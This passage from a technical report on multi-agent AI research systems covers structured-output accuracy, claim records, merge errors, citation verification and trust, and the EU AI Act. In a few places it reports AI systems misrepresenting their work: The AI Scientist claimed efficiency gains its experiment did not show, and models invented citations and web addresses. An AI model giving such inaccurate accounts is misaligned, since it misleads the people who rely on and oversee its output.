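| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) confirmed Kurt's conclusion for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% with free text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON format. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 92.7% and 65.9%, respectively. The original study had serious flaws, but fixing the prompts didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy for every model.

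Later studies also found losses. In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025), models attempted difficult maths problems using plans written in either ordinary language or JSON. Their results were up to 18.9% better, in relative terms, with the ordinary-language plans.

Software can enforce a format through *constrained decoding*, which blocks any next token that would break it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measures the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. For six open models on maths, science and logic, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when only asked for a format. However, enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by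 59 points, because the model wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculations.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, explain why enforcement alone shouldn't hurt. Suppose the model would give the right answer in the right format with probability *P*. Blocking invalid tokens raises this to

P′ = P / Z

*Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step of the right answer, multiplied across the steps, so it can't exceed 1. If *P* is 0.60 and *Z* is 0.80, then *P*′ is 0.75. The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay fixed, and it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. It therefore doesn't rule out a loss when the model has to reason inside JSON.

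The proof also assumes that the format allows the right answer. If a study doesn't report its bleeding rate but the record's value field accepts only numbers, the right answer has a probability of zero, and the worker has to invent a number to complete the record. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites a similar problem in image analysis, where forcing a structure led models to report objects that didn't exist. Each field should therefore accept "not reported".

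A more complex record can also lower accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 difficult maths problems with JSON formats of increasing size. It scored 90.3% with one reasoning field, 86.0% with structured steps, and 55.3% with a long nested format. Most of the last drop came from responses running out of tokens. In a related test, 49% of responses reached the 2,048-token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 increased the score from 52.5% to 84.0%, compared with 88.7% for free text. GPT-4o-mini, however, lost 28 points without reaching the limit.

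Fan concludes that stronger models can handle such formats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on these problems with or without JSON. But when Fan later reran the long format, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. That may be right, but the lower scores make it less certain that Sonnet can handle the format. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.092).

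### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model solve the problem in ordinary text and then convert the result to the required format. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has a model write a free-form draft, then uses constrained decoding to produce the JSON from it. The table combines its results on maths word problems with Fan's on harder ones.

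| Model | Format while reasoning | Reasoning first | Free text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 15.2% | 39.0% | – |
| Model with 1.5 billion parameters | 49.4% | 73.9% | – |

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that a separate formatting pass significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them for 2. Letting the model think privately before writing the formatted answer improved results for 43 but worsened them for 11.

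A separate pass roughly doubled the number of tokens in earlier tests. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, avoids this by letting the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, after which the software enforces the format for the rest of the same response. The method added fewer than 15 tokens in their later experiments.

A research worker does most of its reasoning while searching, so writing structured records at the end adds few tokens. If its full log has 50,000 tokens, 20 records of 120 tokens each add 2,400, or about 5%. Rereading the sources to find exact quotations would add more.

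A correct format doesn't guarantee correct contents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test with three models, enforcing the format changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

### What fits a schema badly

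A schema, the list of fields in a record, works best for findings that its designer expected. An argument is harder to store because its parts depend on each other. Suppose the trial report argues that the drug probably didn't cause most of the bleeding, because 9 of the 12 patients were also taking aspirin and most of those 9 bled soon after starting it. Three records could hold the count, the timing and the conclusion. Unless another field links them, the aggregator could print the conclusion without its reasons, or drop the conclusion and keep the count.

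Structured aggregation can also lose context. The registry might include only patients who had already taken the drug for a month without problems, which would make its bleeding rate lower than the rate among new patients. A worker could record this in the scope field, but only if it identified the detail as relevant to the rate.

Unexpected findings are more likely to be lost because the schema may have no field for them. If worker A is looking for bleeding and the trial report mentions three cases of liver failure, a schema with fields only for bleeding and dosage leaves A nowhere to record them.

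Rules that favour repeated claims can remove unexpected findings. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) grouped claims from social media and set aside every group drawn from fewer than five posts. This made sense for a study of persistent claims, but a similar threshold in an aggregator would delete a liver warning that only one worker had found.

A free-text field for "anything else that affects the answer" would help with all of these problems. A program can't merge such notes by fixed rules, so it should concatenate them unchanged. The program can also keep each worker's full prose with that worker's records, so that a writer or reader can recover an argument split across fields.

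### False merges and false splits

When the aggregator groups equivalent claims, it can combine claims that differ (a *false merge*), often because similar wording hides a difference in scope. It can also separate two statements of the same claim (a *false split*).

False splits tend to come from different wording or missing details. In one example from *Claim2Vec* (2026), a general-purpose text-comparison model split one group of claims across four clusters. A model trained for this task misplaced only one of the claims, probably because it lacked several key terms found in the others.

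False splits exaggerate disagreement and false merges hide it, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out for repeated answers. A false split could make a well-supported finding look like several findings with one source each. A false merge is usually more dangerous in medicine because it can attach a real source to a dose that the source never recommended.

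Measured error rates vary widely with the material:

- *MELD* wrongly merged 1 of 78 pairs that should have stayed apart, or 1.3%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as 6.9%. It correctly merged 77% of the pairs that belonged together and missed the rest. When the researchers relied on similarity without checking for contradictions, false merges rose to 7 of 78. They constructed these test cases, so the rates may not apply to ordinary reports.
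- *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites audits that found about 94% accuracy in grouping short factual answers, which are much easier to compare than research findings.
- *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) grouped criticisms from different reviews of the same scientific paper. Where a detector had flagged no reviews, one model made only 87 links for every 100 that a majority of three models made, so it probably split some shared criticisms.
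- *MultiClaimNet* (2025) asked three models whether claims from different clusters matched. Their agreement fell to between 41 and 69%. The researchers kept only the roughly 8,500 of 25,000 pairs on which all three agreed, because a looser rule produced false merges.

A single wrong match can affect many statements. Suppose 16 statements make one claim and 16 others make a different claim. If the aggregator groups all statements connected by a chain of matches, one false match between the two sets creates 16 × 16, or 256, wrong pairs. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) studied a procedure that doesn't check every pair and may never check the falsely matched one. On average, it produces about 6 wrong pairs for groups of 16 and about 14 for groups of 64. Some of these are pairs that belong together but were separated because of the false match.

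People can correct the groups by hand, but this takes work. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, a program reduced the claims about US elections to 9,332 clusters. The researchers removed the rare ones and reviewed the rest, splitting overly broad clusters and merging duplicates, which left 594 claims. For a single research report, it makes more sense to leave doubtful pairs separate and flag them, since a reader can ignore a duplicate more easily than notice a difference that merging has hidden.

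### The overhead of records

The size of a record depends mainly on its quotation and its scope. A record of 120 tokens might look like this:

| Part of the record | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | 20 |
| Value and unit | 8 |
| Scope | 20 |
| Date and source | 12 |
| Source span | 30 |
| Worker and support status | 10 |
| Field names and punctuation | 20 |

If ten workers return 20 records each, at 120 tokens per record, the total is 24,000 tokens. Ten condensed prose findings of 1,000 tokens each would total 10,000. Both fit easily in a context window of 256,000 tokens, but the model can write the answer without every field. If the program keeps the sources and quotations and sends the model only the claim, value, scope and a record number, each record takes about 50 tokens, and the total falls to 10,000, the same as for prose.

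Comparing the records can take many more tokens than passing them on. Two hundred records make 19,900 pairs. If a language model judges each pair separately and reads 50 tokens per record, it reads almost 2 million tokens, not counting instructions. *MultiClaimNet* reduced this work by comparing each cluster only with its 20 nearest neighbours, according to a similarity measure that takes less compute. For 200 records, that would mean at most 4,000 pairs and 400,000 tokens. However, the aggregator can't directly match two statements of the same claim if that measure ranks them far apart.

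Format has a smaller effect. In *LDP* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to exchange messages, plain text used an average of 1,215 tokens, JSON used 1,128, and a more compact format with typed fields used 765. Mistakes in long records can also force a retry. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), models wrote a simple user record correctly in JSON on 94.8% of first attempts, but a longer company record on only 18.6%.

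Records can still save tokens overall. The JSON version of *BatchDAG* used 69,000 tokens per query, while the prose version used about 80,000 because later steps had to work out again what the summaries left out.

### A correct trace to a false source

Suppose 12 of the 48 patients recorded in the registry as having major bleeding never had it, and were counted only because a clerk entered the wrong code. The true rate is 36 of 1,200, or 3.0%. Worker B's record still quotes the registry report exactly, and the program divides 48 by 1,200 correctly. The resulting 4.0% is wrong, even though the doctor can trace it to the right sentence in the right report.

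The five-stage experiment has the same limit. The framework's 97% measures how faithfully the agents repeated the claims, not how many were true. Cao and Dou started with claims that the evidence didn't support, so a perfect result meant passing an unsupported claim through all five agents unchanged, with its status still attached. They state that the framework doesn't verify claims or stop agents from passing them on.

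Falsely marking a worker's output as verified can do more harm than omitting provenance. *LDP* compared decisions by a synthesizing model that received accurate, misleading or no provenance. The average quality score was 7.65 with accurate provenance and about the same with no provenance. When the researchers raised one worker's stated confidence to 0.99 and marked its output as verified, the model relied on that worker too heavily and the score fell to 6.85. The message format in *LDP* therefore has separate fields for whether anyone checked the output and what the result was.

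## Checking a combined result when errors are costly

A doctor who uses a combined result to set a dose has to decide which claims to check and how thoroughly. A cited claim can fail in at least five ways. The table gives a check for each, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Check | Drug example | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source exists | The label is a real document | A program |
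| The span is in the source | The label contains the sentence about halving the dose | A program |
| The span entails the claim | The sentence supports a recommendation, but not a claim that the dose is safe | A model for a first pass, a person for claims that could do harm |
| The source is reliable | The label is current, and the registry counted its cases correctly | A person; a program can look up dates and newer versions |
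| The result shows known conflicts | The answer gives both bleeding rates with their definitions | A program if the records state scopes in fixed terms, otherwise a person |

Checking that a source exists isn't enough, because a true claim can have an invented source and a real source can be irrelevant. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a report that correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a web address that had never existed. *BizSage* (2026) checked the references in 20 texts by each of several research agents. InternAgent-1.5 invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The researchers were comparing these agents with their own system, for which they reported no invented references.

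The search for quoted text works only if the program can open the cited page. If the report cites a page without quoting it, someone has to find the relevant passage first.

Even a real page on the right topic may not support the claim. In another example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a report stated that the UK competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. In the benchmark, 10 to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations.

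Judging a source's reliability requires knowledge that may not be in the source, such as how a registry coded its patients. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research system that scores the quality of its sources and records disagreements between them, but its developers still want people to check its drafts before using them in medicine, law or finance. *CompareDR* (2026) found that its automatic evaluator agreed with people on 69 of 80 comparisons between reports. Some of the remaining disagreements were about the quality of the evidence.

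The check for conflicts covers only conflicts in what the workers found. If a third study contradicts both bleeding rates and no worker read it, someone has to search again to find it. *DeepFact* (2026) automates this search with an agent that reads the whole report for context and then runs its own searches for each claim. A language model summarizes the documents the agent finds, so the agent can make some of the same mistakes as the synthesis it is checking.

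### Checking a claim in prose and in a record

Suppose the doctor wants to check the sentence "Major bleeding affected 3.0% of treated patients in a clinical trial" in a text without links. She first has to work out which trial it means and find the report. Searching the report for "3.0%" finds nothing, because the report gives the result as 12 of 400 patients. She has to find those numbers, do the division and look elsewhere for the definition of major bleeding. If she can't find the numbers, she doesn't know whether the claim is unsupported or she has the wrong trial.

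With record A2, she opens the named report, searches for the quoted sentence and compares it with the claim. The record also points to A1, which has the definition. She should still read the text around the quotation, since a nearby sentence could limit what it means.

Prose can take a lot of work to check even when all the material is at hand. Hirsch and colleagues' instructions required a human annotator judging one sentence of a report to look through the system's plan, several one-page research notes and a numbered list of sources. The citation could be beside the sentence, in an earlier paragraph or in a list at the end.

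Suppose a claim takes ten minutes to check in unlinked prose and two minutes from a record. Checking sixty claims would then take ten hours from the prose or two hours from the records. These times are hypothetical and exclude judging the source's reliability, which takes about as long either way.

### What a sample can miss

A reader without time for every claim might check a few at random. If 6 of a report's 60 claims are unsupported and the reader checks 10, the chance of meeting none of the 6 is

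(54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51) ≈ 0.32

So nearly a third of such readers would find nothing wrong. Checking more claims helps:

| Claims checked | Chance of meeting no unsupported claim |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 23 | 5% |
| 30 | 1% |

Finding no unsupported claims in a random sample of 10 is weak evidence that a report is sound. Even if 14 of the 60 claims were unsupported, the sample would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

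Random sampling can estimate how common errors are, but it's a poor way to find one dangerous error. If only the dosing claim is wrong, a reader who checks 10 of 60 claims at random will miss it five times out of six. The doctor should always check the dose and its lower limit, and use a random sample only for claims that matter less.

### False alarms from an automated checker

An automated checker can examine every claim, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. For the same report, the average results are:

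| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

Half the flags are false because supported claims are nine times as common as unsupported ones. If only 2% of the claims were unsupported, about 84% of the flags would be false. A system that deleted every flagged claim would therefore remove many supported claims.

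The checker is still useful if a person reviews the flags. A reviewer who reads about 11 flagged claims finds 5.4 of the 6 unsupported ones on average, compared with only 1.1 when reading 11 random claims. The claims the checker misses may be the hardest to spot, especially if the checker is built on the same model as the writer.

The checker's mistakes also distort measured error rates. This checker would flag 18% of the claims in a report where 10% are unsupported. Most studies of citations use a language model as the checker, so their percentages are estimates.

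### How reliable citations are now

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. A program split each answer into statements and collected the pages the answer listed. A language model then judged whether each page supported each statement. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose page supports the statement. The last column gives the share of relevant statements that none of the listed pages supports. The results are from August 2025.

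| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The researchers report citation accuracy of 40 to 80% for the deep research systems. The 40% seems to come from Gemini's score, which is 40.3% in their text but 50.3% in their table. GPT-5 deep research also scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which would be a strange coincidence. The judging model's decisions correlated with human labels at only 0.62 on 100 test cases. The large differences between systems are probably real, but the exact figures may not be reliable.

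Citation accuracy can be high even when most of a report's statements lack support, because it measures only the citations the report includes. YouChat's deep research mode had the second-highest accuracy in the table, yet three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in its sources.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, scored reports on 100 difficult tasks adapted from its users' requests. Perplexity's own system, running Claude Opus 4.6, did best, with 64.6% for citation quality and 67.9% for factual accuracy. These are weighted scores on a list of criteria, such as whether the report cites a particular primary source, so the citation score is not the percentage of citations that were correct. Scores also depended heavily on which model was the judge. Perplexity's system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet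 4.5, although all three ranked it first.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked only whether cited web addresses worked. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Among ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, the rate of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%. The researchers call these rates lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so some of the pages they counted as invented may once have existed.

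This error is the easiest to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests web addresses and let them replace any that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By another count in the same paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were still probably invented. The smaller GPT-5 nano often ran the test but then proposed the same bad addresses again. The experiment did not check whether the new pages supported the claims.

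That test is much harder to pass. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests to citations from 14 models, all using the same kind of research agent. The table shows some of the results, where "supported" means that a judging model found the claim's facts in the cited page.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
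| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only glances at the cited pages would find almost nothing wrong with most of these reports. Newer models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5.

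Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but a true claim fails the test if its cited page doesn't contain it. The method may also be too strict. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence in that passage, even if the model meant it only for the last one. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about.

When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which source contained which fact. Dividing the searches among workers might help, because each would have fewer sources to keep track of, but the study didn't test this. An orchestrator would also still have to combine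 the findings.

These studies measure different things, so together they don't show whether citations are improving over time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, warns that a report can score well for quality even when individual citations can't be verified. When an error would have serious consequences, a working link or a good overall score is a poor substitute for checking the cited passage.

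### Whether readers open citations

The available studies suggest that most readers rarely check. In a March 2024 experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. They checked the citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. A check may have meant just hovering over a citation to see its address.

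Citations still raised trust. One citation raised it about as much as five, and even citations taken at random from other people's questions raised it, though less than relevant ones did. Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect in a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. References increased trust in AI-generated search answers by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid. People who trusted the answers more also clicked more but spent less time evaluating them, so clicking a link doesn't necessarily mean that someone is checking the answer carefully.

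Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the model was in parts of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. An aggregator that shows whether each claim is supported might similarly make readers doubt sound claims, although the result of an actual check is better information than a model's confidence.

For their small study *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students still hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

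Nothing important depended on the answers in these experiments, and the participants were not doctors or lawyers making decisions at work. Professionals may check more, but it would be risky for a developer to assume that adding links is enough. It seems safer to have a program check the sources and spans before the reader sees the result, and a named person check the claims that could do harm.

### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

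*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard for measuring how easy a research system's output is to check. Its basic requirement is that an independent reviewer can verify a claim with far less effort than it took to produce, using only the output, the cited sources and a provenance graph.

The graph connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each connection has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting connection also has a strength from 0 to 1. The standard has four measures, shown here with invented values for a drug report:

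| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to their sources, divided by all claims | 9 of 10, or 0.90 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source entails the claim, divided by all citations | 8 of 12, or 0.67 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts that the report shows, divided by all conflicts between its sources | 1 of 2, or 0.50 |
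| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 3 minutes |

A system can attach a source to every claim even when the sources don't support the claims, so it is useful to keep coverage separate from soundness. In the reports that Onweller and colleagues tested, the links worked and led to relevant pages, but those pages often didn't contain the facts they were cited for.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary logs can't replace a provenance graph, because logs don't link claims to evidence. They give the example of The AI Scientist, an automated research system that wrote a paper claiming better training efficiency although its experiment had used more computing power. Independent evaluators had to read the code and logs for hours to work out what had happened. The example shows that checking can be slow without claim-level links, but it doesn't measure how much time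 a provenance graph would have saved.

They also answer the objection that continuous checking would make agents too slow. They argue that a short delay does less harm than an error found after other people have relied on it. That is plausible for a drug dose, but less so for a question where a mistake does little harm. They add that checks on the graph can run in milliseconds per claim. This may be true for following the graph's connections, but a model or a person still has to decide whether a passage entails a claim.

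The standard has other gaps. Calculating contradiction transparency requires a complete list of the conflicts between sources, which is hard to produce. None of the four measures accounts for source reliability, so a report based on the registry's miscoded cases could get a perfect score. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, but checking one subtle inference can take longer than checking ten copied numbers.

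The paper is a proposal and contains no experiment. It applies three of the measures to one constructed example with four sources and three claims, and doesn't measure audit effort. The example is also inconsistent, because the paper explains a soundness score of 0.25 in one place as one valid citation out of four and in another as one traceable claim out of four, although there are only three claims.

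### Medicine and law

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer who had submitted a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. The simplest check, looking up the cases in a legal database, would have shown that they were fake. The case is not an example of a faulty merge, because the citations came from a chatbot and not from combining several workers' findings.

Rao and colleagues found that 17.4% of the links in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to experts' healthcare questions didn't work, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these links led to pages that once existed, but a doctor can't use them to check a claim unless she finds an archived copy.

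Overall scores can look more reassuring. On *DRACO*, the best system scored 90.2% on law and 80.5% on medicine, well above its average of 70.5%. But only about three criteria per task in these fields covered citations, and the benchmark's 100 tasks are spread over ten fields, so each field has few. However, the benchmark can deduct 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation and awards at most 20 for a correct fact, so one such error would usually reduce a report's score to zero.

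An average over many reports can still hide that error from the doctor, who has only one report. A program can find the label's lower limit for kidney filtration, but it can't decide what dose to give a patient below that limit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. It includes systems that help courts research facts and law, and systems that decide which emergency patients need care first. A general research tool doesn't count as high-risk just because a doctor or lawyer uses it.

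Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

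These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 12 requires logs of events, but not a link from each claim to a passage. Claim records would provide that link and make it easier for the person overseeing the system to judge the output, which is an aim of Article 14.
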